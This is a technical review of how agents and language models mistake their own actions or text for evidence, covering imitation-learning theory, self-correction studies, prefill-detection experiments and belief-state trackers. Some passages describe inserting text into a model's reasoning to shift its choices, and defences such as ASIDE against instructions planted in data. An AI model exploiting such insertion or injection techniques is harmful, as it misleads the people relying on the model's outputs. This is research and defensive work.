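A related problem in imitation learning, *causal confusion*, needs a different remedy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses the usual example, in which a driving model's input shows both the road and the dashboard. A hazard makes the human driver brake, which turns on the brake indicator, and the model may learn to brake when the indicator is on. Researchers working on causal confusion generally assume that the true cause is in the model's input, and try to make the model use it. In self-delusion, the cause is missing from the input, and the agent treats its own actions as evidence about that cause.

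### Teaching with an expert present

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure that makes a model intervene on its own actions. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws the hidden state θ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. The agent assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then samples its own action from those probabilities.
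3. The expert names the action they would take at this point. The agent's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. The trainer then discards the expert's answer, so it has no effect on what happens next.
4. The agent predicts what the environment will return after the action that the agent itself chose. The environment responds, and the agent receives a similar penalty based on the probability it gave to the actual response.
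5. The agent's memory takes in its own action and the response, and the cycle repeats from step 2 with the same θ.

Step 3 is *counterfactual teaching* because it scores the agent on an action that nobody took, and Step 4 is *factual teaching* because it uses what happened.

The procedure works because the agent chooses its actions in training without seeing θ, just as it will after training. Over many rounds in which it randomly opens box 1, it finds the prize half the time and the frog half the time, so predicting the prize with probability one half gives the lowest average penalty. Ortega and colleagues prove that, in general, the predictions with the lowest average penalty treat all the agent's past actions as interventions, provided that the model is flexible enough to represent those predictions.

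The expert has to be available throughout training, because the agent needs to know what the expert would do in situations that the agent's own choices created. An older method called DAgger also has an expert say what to do in the situations a learner gets into. It was designed to prepare the learner for situations missing from the expert's records, a problem that shrinks with more data. But more data does not remove the bias that a hidden common cause creates in ordinary imitation, so the agent still needs the expert's answers. Vuorio and colleagues found that DAgger removed most of the problem in three simulated control tasks and quickly approached the performance of an imitator that knew the hidden information.

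An expert who can see the hidden state is still a poor model for an agent that can't. For example, an expert who can see the disk doesn't need to list a directory after creating it. An agent trained on that expert's answers could learn to be suitably unsure whether the directory exists, but it would never see anyone check. Vuorio and colleagues note that treating past actions as interventions doesn't guarantee that an agent will discover the hidden state as quickly as it could, which may require deliberate exploration. *RAIL* (2026) similarly reports that a teacher with private information can take contradictory actions in situations that look identical to the student, and that querying the same teacher on the student's own attempts doesn't resolve the mismatch.

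### Why recordings are not enough

Ortega and colleagues explain why training on recordings of an expert, which would cost less than using a live one, generally fails. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the agent opens box 2 in training. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but in that round the prize was in box 2. An agent trained on recordings matched to its choices would find the prize every time, so it would again learn to treat its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. More recordings of the same kind would not help. They left the problem open in 2021.

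Vuorio and colleagues then showed that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden state must stay fixed within each recording, and each recording must be infinitely long and include every action in every situation infinitely often. A learner can then work out from each recording how the recorded environment responds to every action. After training, it compares the responses it receives with those in the recordings and ignores how likely the expert was to choose each action. The bandit expert meets the conditions in principle, since it pulls every arm now and then. The expert in the box problem never opens the wrong box, so no number of recordings would be enough.

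The practical method uses access to the environment instead of a live expert. The agent first explores without knowing the hidden state and learns to infer it from the environment's responses. It then uses that skill to interpret the expert's recordings. In the three control tasks, the method clearly outperformed ordinary imitation, matching DAgger in two and coming close in the third.

### Training on the model's own attempts

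Douglas and colleagues asked whether a model could lose the delusion without an expert, by training further on its own attempts and their real outcomes. In the box problem, the training data would include rounds in which the model opened a box at random and found a frog. A model that fits this data learns to predict the prize half the time. They prove this for a model that fits the new data perfectly, assuming that the hidden state varies independently of the agent's choices and that the environment returns the true result.

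One test of the idea used a simulated padlock with 15 switches, which opens when all of them match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code stayed the same in every game, and the last five changed. The recorded experts knew the full code, so they flipped only the switches that needed it, and the lock opened. A small model trained on these games learned the first ten digits. It could only guess the other five, but after flipping some of those switches, it predicted that the lock was about to open.

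The researchers measured the delusion by comparing the model's predicted chance of the lock opening with the true chance, on a scale where zero means perfect agreement. After the model trained on its own games, with failures marked as failures, the measure fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so this training mainly improved its predictions about whether it had opened the lock. A third model, trained only on random play, succeeded in 0.05% of games, which suggests that the expert recordings were still useful as a first stage.

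The training data must include the true outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's unchecked text goes back into its training data, further training will only confirm its delusions.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure in which the hidden cause is the kind of player choosing the actions. In their three-round card game, three diamonds in a row always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few of those who started with a diamond played two more. A model that imitates winners is therefore more likely to start with a heart, even though it could play three diamonds and be sure to win. It chooses its first card as if its later choices would be random, like those of the players in its data.

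In theory, repeatedly training such a model on its own winning games would lead it to the best strategy. Douglas and colleagues tried this with noughts and crosses against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of further training, the model's average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Their measure of the underlying mismatch did not fall, which is consistent with the theory, since the theory predicts a fall only in the long run.

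### Evidence from language models

The padlock and card games are far simpler than a language model's usual tasks. The experiments on language models test parts of the account, but none of those described here varies a hidden common cause while keeping everything else the same.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the small language model Gemma2 2B played a bandit with ten arms. The more often an action appeared in its input, the more certain the model became of choosing it again, even when the action's reward was low. Self-delusion would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to continue repetitive text. The 27-billion-parameter version favoured the most rewarding of the few actions it had tried and didn't have the smaller model's bias towards frequent ones.

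Training a model on bandit problems can reduce its losses without stopping it from settling on an arm too early. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models with 7 billion parameters lost less reward overall than the untrained model but were more likely to abandon the best arm. In each run, they chose that arm either almost always or very rarely. This pattern resembles the conditioning runs in Ortega and colleagues' illustration, although greedy choice is enough to explain it.

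Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors in a model's history affect its later accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and at every turn asked them to add the number for a new word to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake did not make later turns count as wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and using a larger model did not solve the problem.

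The prompt contained all the information the task required, so no fact about the world was hidden. The hidden cause could instead be the writer, as in the card game. A history full of mistakes suggests a careless writer, whose next sum is likely to be wrong too. Sinha and colleagues offer the similar explanation that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text.

The effect disappeared in recent *thinking* models, which write out their reasoning before they answer and typically go through reinforcement learning. That fits the prediction that training a model on its own attempts helps, but the improvement could also come from the extra reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that inserting errors into a model's reasoning substantially lowered the success rate of every model tested except R1,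 a thinking model from DeepSeek.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models self-correction without reinforcement learning by training them to fix planted errors (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*). The training brought no significant improvement. Even when a model caught one of its own errors, it often repeated the same mistake. The planted errors differed from the models' own, and Wu and colleagues think this difference helps explain why training on a model's own attempts works better.

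However, reinforcement learning may not remove the effect in general. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10–20%. The new answers tended to have the same structure as the failed ones. Neither external feedback nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect.

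A false report of an observation in an agent's own reasoning can also change what it does next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an agent moving through a grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence claiming that it had looked at the grid again and that its second-choice move was correct, although it had received no new observation. The agent's preferred move switched to the suggested one in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. This does not show whether the same sentence would have had less effect if it had come from someone else.

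### When the teacher has seen the answer

Developers now often train a language model, the student, to imitate a teacher that has more information, like the expert in the box problem. In *self-distillation*, the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains extra information, such as the correct solution. The student generates an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

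Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, had models state a confidence after each answer. Training raised average stated confidence in all eight combinations of two models, two kinds of task and two training methods, to between 88% and 99.6%. Accuracy rose faster, so by their own figures the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight, although they conclude that training made overconfidence worse. In one case, Qwen3-8B trained on tool use, confidence largely stopped distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09, because the model gave nearly every answer almost complete confidence.

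An informed teacher doesn't have to pass on false certainty. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that under one common training objective, the best student reproduces the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the student can't see. In the box problem, that average is one half. Ortega and colleagues' logarithmic penalty also makes the best student reproduce this average. Zhang, Peng and colleagues used a different objective, which they argue pushes the student towards the teacher's certainty. They then changed the confidence target from the teacher's confidence to the share of the student's own attempts that had succeeded. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, average confidence was 32 percentage points above accuracy before the change and 0.7 points below it afterwards.

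## Whether language models can tell their own words from words they were given

An agent can discount its own sentence "The directory now exists" only if it can tell that it wrote the sentence. Psychologists call the human version of this ability *reality monitoring*, which means judging whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. In the standard account, memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People use these differences to judge the source, but they make systematic mistakes, such as remembering an imagined word as one they saw.

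*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a word-pair test from this research. In each trial, the model receives a cue word. Half the time the cue comes with a partner word, which the model has to copy, and otherwise the partner is blank and the model has to make one up. The model then says whether the partner was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The six open models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

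### Judging the source immediately

In the first experiment, the models judged each word's source soon after copying or inventing it, either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six models identified their own words every time. The task was easy because the exchange still contained the blank they had filled. A model that always answered "internal" would also have scored 100% on its own words, and answers leaned toward "internal" in eight of the twelve combinations of model and format.

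Some models were worse at recognising words they had been given. When the task was spread over several turns, Llama 3.3 70B recognised all of these words, but the smallest Gemma model recognised only 47.9%.

Many of these errors began with bad copying. In the single-reply format, the same Gemma model wrote something other than the supplied word in 63.2% of trials. If a model replaces the supplied word with one of its own and then calls that word "internal", it is hard to call the judgement wrong. When they had copied the word correctly, most models were right more than 90% of the time, but the small Gemma model was right only 53.5% of the time in the multi-turn format.

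### Judging the source after a delay

In the second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before the researchers asked about any of them. They then showed it the cue words one at a time and asked where each partner had come from. In half the conversations, they also told the model after each trial whether its last response had been correct. The averages over 4,800 conversations were:

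| Condition | Own words identified | Supplied words identified | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| Both conditions | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Without feedback, the models called most of their own words "external". For an agent, this mistake is more dangerous than the reverse, because it makes a guess look like an observation.

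If the whole conversation fit into the context length, which the researchers left at the software's default, the prompt still contained a transcript showing which partners had been blank, even after the delay. In that case, the models had the evidence they needed but failed to find or use it.

Feedback changed which mistakes the models made more than how many they made. *Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell two sources apart from a bias towards one answer. Write H for the share of the model's own words that it calls its own, and F for the share of supplied words that it calls its own. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

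d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the sources apart, and a positive c means it leans towards "external". Without feedback, the models averaged a d′ of 0.42 and a c of 0.51. With feedback, they averaged a d′ of 0.33 and a c of zero. On average, feedback removed the bias but did not make the models better at telling the sources apart.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most models but 2.01 for Llama 3.3 70B on the shorter lists. Feedback raised Llama's score to 2.28. The smallest Gemma model's score fell to −0.95, which means it systematically swapped the two answers. Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7.

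### Confidence in the source judgement

After the delay, the models were about as confident in their incorrect source judgements as in their correct ones. Within the same conversation, average confidence differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.013). Confidence was 0.06 points higher on correct judgements than on incorrect ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. In the first experiment, by contrast, the models were clearly more confident in their correct judgements.

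Confidence depended far more on which model answered. The most confident model was a version of Gemma 3 27B. Without feedback, it misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations.

Even a model that judges sources well can give misleading confidence ratings. Llama 3.3 70B told the sources apart best when it had feedback on the shorter lists, but the AUROC of its confidence was then 0.34, meaning it tended to be more confident when wrong than when right. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in its confidence between its own words and supplied words. Among supplied words alone, the link between its confidence and its accuracy became stronger.

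Any method that relies on a model's reported confidence has a problem if the model can't tell its own words from words it was given. An agent's confidence that the directory `archive` exists should depend on whether it read a file listing or only wrote that the directory was there. If it mistakes its own sentence for a listing, it has an apparent reason to report high confidence. Asking how sure it is of the source won't expose the mistake if it reports being equally sure when it is wrong.

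The experiment measured the models' confidence about where a word came from, not about whether a statement was true, so the same models might still give useful confidence figures for facts. Word pairs are also much simpler than tool outputs. A file listing has a distinctive format that might make its source easier to recognise, though a summary can remove that format. The models were small or older, came from only two families, and were much less capable than the strongest models of October 2026.

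### Noticing words put in the model's mouth

Studies of more capable models have mostly tested for the opposite mistake, in which a model takes someone else's text for its own. Many interfaces let a user or tester write part of the model's reply, called a *prefill*, which the model then continues.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a version of work that Anthropic released in 2025, tested whether Claude models could recognise a prefill, and how. The experiment went as follows:

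1. The model reads a sentence, and the user asks for the word that comes to mind.
2. The researcher forces the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the exchange but adds a pattern for "bread" to the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally) while it reads the original sentence.

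With the added pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to write "bread" and made up a reason for thinking of it. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" pattern after the forced reply. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not only on whether the word looked odd in the transcript. This mechanism resembles the brain's copies of its motor commands.

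The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in many other models. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey asked models directly whether someone had added a concept to their activations, and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials under the best settings. A random word is also unusually easy to recognize as inserted.

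More plausible insertions are harder to detect. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that each model answered the same way in all seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of its previous text had been inserted.

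Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that contradicted its usual preference, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. With the most effective prompt, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual preference. A model can therefore abandon an inserted position without identifying the text as inserted.

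Results on transcripts of agents at work were less consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at telling its own software-repair attempts from those of other models, but it was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to label an attempt as their own if it had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 labelled most of its own successful attempts as not its own. Some of the apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in the transcripts. These models seem to use whatever cues are available, so a model that recognises its own work in one setting may not do so in another.

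Models also rarely use this ability unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced individual assistant turns in existing conversations and tested 14 models. The best model ranked altered turns above original ones with an AUROC of 0.80 when asked about the replacements, but the models almost never mentioned them when asked only to continue the conversation. An agent in the middle of a task is usually in the second situation, because nobody has asked it who wrote each turn.

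### Recognition without a report

A model's predictions can change when it reads its own text, even if the model doesn't mention the source. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the others. Every model's next-token predictions had lower entropy, meaning they were more certain, when it read its own answers.

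The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It also depended on training, and was absent in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 after its initial training on text. It appeared after training on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and later training stages extended it to text elsewhere.

Recognising its own text, in this implicit sense, doesn't make a model more cautious, because it makes the model more certain about the next word. That certainty is different from a stronger belief about the world. To avoid self-delusion, the model would have to both recognise its own text and give it no weight as evidence.

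When G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether its answer had been prefilled, it used a different mechanism. In one example, they asked it to think of a food and forced its answer to begin "Haggis is". For five topics on which the model reliably noticed such prefills, it gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the answer "prefilled". The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the question with the one it would have had if the user had asked about the prefilled subject, such as haggis. The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four. The model appears to have compared the text with what it was going to say, and its verdict did not depend on the internal measure of surprise that influenced its entropy.

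G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose prompts alternate between text the agents wrote and large amounts of tool output. They say they do not know how the effect behaves in that setting.

### Labels and writing style

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that changing only the role label on a message containing an error affected whether models explicitly flagged the error. Other cues also influence how a model treats a claim. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), results from probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) suggest that models represent who is speaking more by style than by the label on the text.

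Some models also have a more specific internal marker of authorship. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes coordinates in a model's activations that mark a message as its own. Copying these coordinates into a user's message made the model claim to have written it. Twelve of the models studied had no such marker, so it is not a general feature of chat models.

### Giving each source its own encoding

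Instead of leaving the model to work out the source from labels and style, developers can build it into every token. A model normally starts by converting each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The word "exists" gets the same embedding whether it comes from a tool or from the model itself. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second list of numbers that depends on the source:

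input = embedding of the token + embedding of the source

The method learns one source embedding each for system instructions, user messages, data and the model's own output. This is similar to using separate symbols for a model's own words, as Ortega and colleagues recommended, but it doesn't double the vocabulary. Later versions include *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), which learns another set of numbers for each source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies source embeddings to Llama 3.1 8B, with markers for five levels of authority and for the model's response.

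Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation instead of a learned addition. They leave the embeddings of instructions unchanged, but split the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and turn every pair (x, y) into (−y, x). The model still has to learn how to use this difference, so they train the modified models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers.

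The experiment covered six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt had an unrelated instruction in either its instruction part or its data part, and a model scored well if it followed the instruction in the instruction part and ignored it in the data part. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard models that had only text markers and an explanatory prompt, with little change in general usefulness. Learned source embeddings gave no consistent improvement over those models.

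These results concern which instructions a model follows, not which claims it treats as true. ASIDE also has only two categories, with no separate one for the model's own output, although Zverev and colleagues suggest that more rotations could represent more sources. Even an encoding with such a category would mark only who wrote a sentence. If the agent writes "The directory now exists" once after reading a file listing and once after a blank output, both sentences get the same source embedding. To tell them apart, the agent also needs a record of what each claim was based on, which a harness can keep outside the model.

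## Keeping a probability distribution over the environment's state

A harness can also store the agent's belief state (a probability for each possible state of the environment) outside the model and update it only when the agent acts or the environment responds. Many agents keep no explicit belief state. Instead, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes, the model infers the current state from the full history each time it chooses an action.

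### The Bayes filter

The standard method for updating a belief state is the *Bayes filter*. It requires a model of the environment, which consists of two sets of probabilities:

- T(s′ | s, a), the *transition model*, is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- Z(o | s′, a), the *observation model*, is the probability that the agent then receives observation o.

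Write b(s) for the probability that the agent currently gives to state s. After each action, the filter computes a new belief in two steps:

Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Correction: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × b̄(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) × b̄(x)

To account for the action, the prediction step takes each possible new state s′ and adds up the probabilities of reaching it from every old state s, each weighted by the old state's probability. The result, b̄, is the belief after acting but before receiving an observation. The correction step then multiplies each state's probability by the probability of receiving the actual observation if that state were the true one. The denominator, in which x runs over all the states, rescales the results so they add up to one.

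The action enters the formulas only through its effects on the environment and on what the agent observes. The filter doesn't use the choice of action as evidence about the state, so it treats actions as interventions in Ortega and colleagues' sense.

If the model is right, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision. Two agents with the same belief therefore have the same best action, even if their histories are very different.

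### The directory as a calculation

Suppose that `archive` doesn't exist at first, and that `mkdir` works 90% of the time. The prediction step then gives:

b̄(exists) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The first product covers the case where the directory already existed, which has probability zero. The second covers the case where it was missing and the command created it. In this example, the blank output is equally likely after success and failure, so the correction step leaves the belief at 0.9.

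The agent now lists the folder. Suppose the listing shows `archive` with probability 0.98 if it exists and 0.01 if it doesn't, with the errors coming from, say, an outdated listing. Listing a folder doesn't change the disk, so the prediction step has no effect. If `archive` is not in the listing, the correction step gives:

b′(exists) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.117 ≈ 0.15

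Suppose instead that the agent skips the listing and writes "directory created". It has seen nothing that depends on whether the command worked, so it is equally likely to write this either way. The two likelihoods cancel in the formula, so the belief stays at 0.9. If the agent mistakes its own sentence for a listing that shows the directory, the belief rises to 0.882 / 0.883, or about 0.999.

| What the agent counts as evidence | Likelihood if `archive` exists | Likelihood if it doesn't | Belief afterwards |
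|---|---|---|---|
| A listing without `archive` | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| A listing with `archive` | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| Its own sentence, treated as its own | Equal | Equal | 0.9 |
| Its own sentence, mistaken for a listing | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

The mistake cuts the agent's estimated chance of being wrong from one in ten to about one in 900.

Counting a real observation twice also distorts the belief. The listing stays in the transcript, and the agent may repeat its contents in a summary. If the filter counted that summary as a second, independent listing without `archive`, the belief would fall from 0.15 to 0.004.

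### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, place a Bayes filter between the environment and the language model. Each step of the agent's work goes as follows:

1. The environment returns an observation. The filter updates its distribution from that observation and the agent's last action.
2. The harness writes a new prompt, which contains a fixed description of the task and the current distribution, with each probability to four decimal places. It leaves out all earlier actions, observations and reasoning.
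3. The model replies with its reasoning and a line that names an action. The harness accepts the action only if it exactly matches one on the list of available actions.
4. The harness executes the action. The model's reasoning goes into a log but not into the next prompt.

An agent built this way could still write "directory created" in its reasoning, but that sentence would not go into the filter or the next prompt.

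Chattopadhayay and Halder set out four axioms for an agent that acts on a proper belief state:

1. The agent can compute its new internal state from the old one, the last action and the new observation, without going back over the history.
2. If two histories produce the same internal state, they also imply the same probabilities for the environment's state and for the next observation.
3. The internal state is a probability distribution over the environment's possible states.
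4. The agent's choice of action depends on the history only through the internal state.

The distribution that the Bayes filter computes satisfies the first three axioms. The fourth constrains the harness, so the engine hides the raw history. An ordinary agent violates the fourth axiom whenever differences in wording or order between two transcripts lead the model to different actions, even though both transcripts support the same belief.

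The paper's *soundness theorem* covers any agent that updates its belief with the Bayes filter and chooses actions from that belief alone. For such an agent, the hidden-state problem is equivalent to an ordinary decision problem whose state is the belief, which the agent can see in full. The agent's rule for choosing actions earns the same expected reward in both problems, so the standard theory of decisions with a visible state applies.

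The theorem doesn't guarantee that the language model chooses good actions. A model that always took the same action, whatever the probabilities, would satisfy all four axioms. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't hold if the language model receives the raw history, and it applies to the real environment only if the transition and observation models are correct.

### The Tiger problem

The main experiment uses the *Tiger problem*, a standard small test of decisions under partial observability. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. It loses 1 point each time it listens, and what it hears indicates the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. The agent gains 10 points for opening the treasure's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's.

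| Reports so far | Probability of the tiger's likelier side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 |
| One | 85% | −6.5 |
| Two that agree | 97% | +6.7 |

Listening takes away only 1 point, so the agent should keep listening until it has heard one side at least two more times than the other.

Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to compare the engine with six baselines. Four used a language model: one that saw only the latest observation, one that also reasoned step by step, one with a growing log of its thoughts and actions, and one that kept its beliefs in prose. The other two were classical planning algorithms, QMDP and POMCP. The abstract describes an evaluation against all six, but they ran only two for lack of budget, the latest-observation agent and the one that kept its beliefs in prose. Each method played the same 40 episodes with GPT-4o, and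 each episode started with one report available.

| | Latest observation only | Beliefs in prose | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right door | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average return, with later rewards discounted | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | −25.75 to 1.75 | −25.75 to 1.75 | −4.41 to 8.24 |
| Average number of times it listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
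| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.234 |

Both baselines opened a door on the first turn of every episode, based on a single report. The engine gave GPT-4o a belief of only 85%, and GPT-4o usually gathered more evidence. The average return was higher with the engine than for the baselines, but the confidence intervals overlap. The paper describes the engine's interval as the only one that excludes zero, but the figures in its table contradict this.

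The comparison also gave the engine's filter the sensor's 85% accuracy, which the prompts for the two baseline agents did not mention. Opening a door at once is the right choice if the reports are more than 90% accurate, so the baselines may have acted sensibly on a wrong assumption about the sensor. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of tracking probabilities from the benefit of knowing the sensor's error rate.

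The calibration scores provide little information about the language model. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for both doors, so a 50–50 belief always scores 0.5. The prose tracker scored exactly 0.5, but the scoring program recorded 50–50 whenever it could not read a summary, so the score may not reflect what the tracker wrote. The latest-observation agent kept no belief, and its score is what the filter would get from one report in each of these episodes. The engine's score measures the filter, which computes its probabilities without GPT-4o.

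Three variations of the engine, each run for 25 episodes, give a sense of how noisy the results are:

| Version | Opened the right door | Average return | Average number of times it listened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard engine, run again | 21 of 25 | −9.23 | 1.28 |
| Without the prediction step | 23 of 25 | −0.19 | 1.40 |
| Without the correction step | 1 of 25 | −16.08 | 19.04 |
| More random sampling from the model | 21 of 25 | −8.83 | 1.00 |

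Without the correction step, the belief never moved from 50–50, and the agent listened until time ran out in 23 of the 25 episodes. Removing the prediction step can't change the belief in this problem, because listening doesn't move the tiger. With or without that step, GPT-4o therefore received the same probabilities after the same reports, so the nine-point gap between the first two versions' average returns is noise. The standard engine's success rate also fell from 95% in the main comparison to 84% in the rerun, close to the baselines' 80%.

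GPT-4o did not always act well on a correct belief. An agent that always chose the action with the highest expected immediate reward, as the prompt instructed, would listen about 1.7 times on average. The version with more random sampling listened 1.00 times on average, so it almost certainly opened some doors when its belief was only at 85%.

On a second task, finding and exploiting weak machines in a simulated network, the prose tracker had the highest average return, but the differences were not statistically significant.

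### Beliefs kept in prose

An agent that lacks the model of the environment needed for a Bayes filter can keep its belief in words instead. In *ABBEL* (2025), the belief starts as "This is the start of the game. No beliefs right now." The agent chooses each action from its instructions and the current belief, without the full history. It then receives an observation and rewrites the belief.

A belief distribution over the environment's state is itself a signal the agent generates. Like a summary of a long conversation, it can retain a claim after the tool output that supported it is gone.

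*Agent-BRACE* (2026) points out that ABBEL and similar methods reduce the belief to the single most likely account of the environment. Its method attaches words expressing uncertainty to each claim, and trains the part that writes the belief together with the part that chooses actions. A later section covers memories stored with numerical probabilities.

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU* (short for Progress-Aware Belief Update), train a model to keep a structured summary instead of free prose. It contains five items:

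- the user's request
- a short description of the current stage of the task
- the actions already tried in this stage
- the actions now available
- earlier observations that the model chose to keep

At each step, the model outputs whether to keep the newest observation, whether the task has reached a new stage, and which action to take. If the stage hasn't changed, the harness adds the last action to the list of those already tried so that the agent doesn't repeat it. Jiang and colleagues created the training data from successful runs, using a language model to identify the actions essential to success and describe the progress each one made.

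Across eight text-based environments from AgentGym, a benchmark suite for agents, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks. ATLAS, the best earlier system trained on the same runs, completed 65.4%, although it did better than PABU in two environments. PABU took 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for an earlier system whose step count was reported.

Most of the improvement probably came from the training data. Jiang and colleagues separated the two in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, using a much smaller model:

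| What the model sees | Actions it learns from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | All actions in successful runs | 48.5% |
| Full history | Only actions that advance the task | 80.5% |
| Full history | All steps, with unhelpful actions replaced by the next useful one | 84.5% |
| PABU's summary | The same replacements | 90.0% |

Changing the training actions added 36 percentage points, and replacing the history with the summary added another 5.5. The summary also halved the amount of text the model had to process.

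Jiang and colleagues state that this summary is not a probabilistic estimate of the environment's state. It can record the current stage as "create the directory" or "move the files", but it can't record a 15% chance that the directory is missing. The experiments measured whether tasks were completed, not whether the model judged its own progress correctly, so they don't show whether the summary reduces confident errors.

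### Letting the agent query the filter

In a second test of the filter, the agent keeps its usual transcript and can also query the filter. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports this test in ALFWorld and two other text games. In ALFWorld, the agent has to find objects hidden in cupboards, drawers and other places. It can ask "where is the egg?" and receive a list of possible locations with their probabilities. At the start, the filter gives the same probability to every location where the game might place the egg. If there are ten such locations and the agent looks in one without finding the egg, the probability for that location drops to zero and the probability for each of the other nine rises from 10% to about 11%.

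Kumar and colleagues compared this with a version that stored everything the agent had seen but, when asked about unseen objects, reported only that the agent had not seen them. The version with a belief did consistently better with both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. This suggests that the agents benefited from information about what remained possible, beyond a record of past observations. However, the filter also had information about which places the game never uses for a given object, which the memory version lacked.

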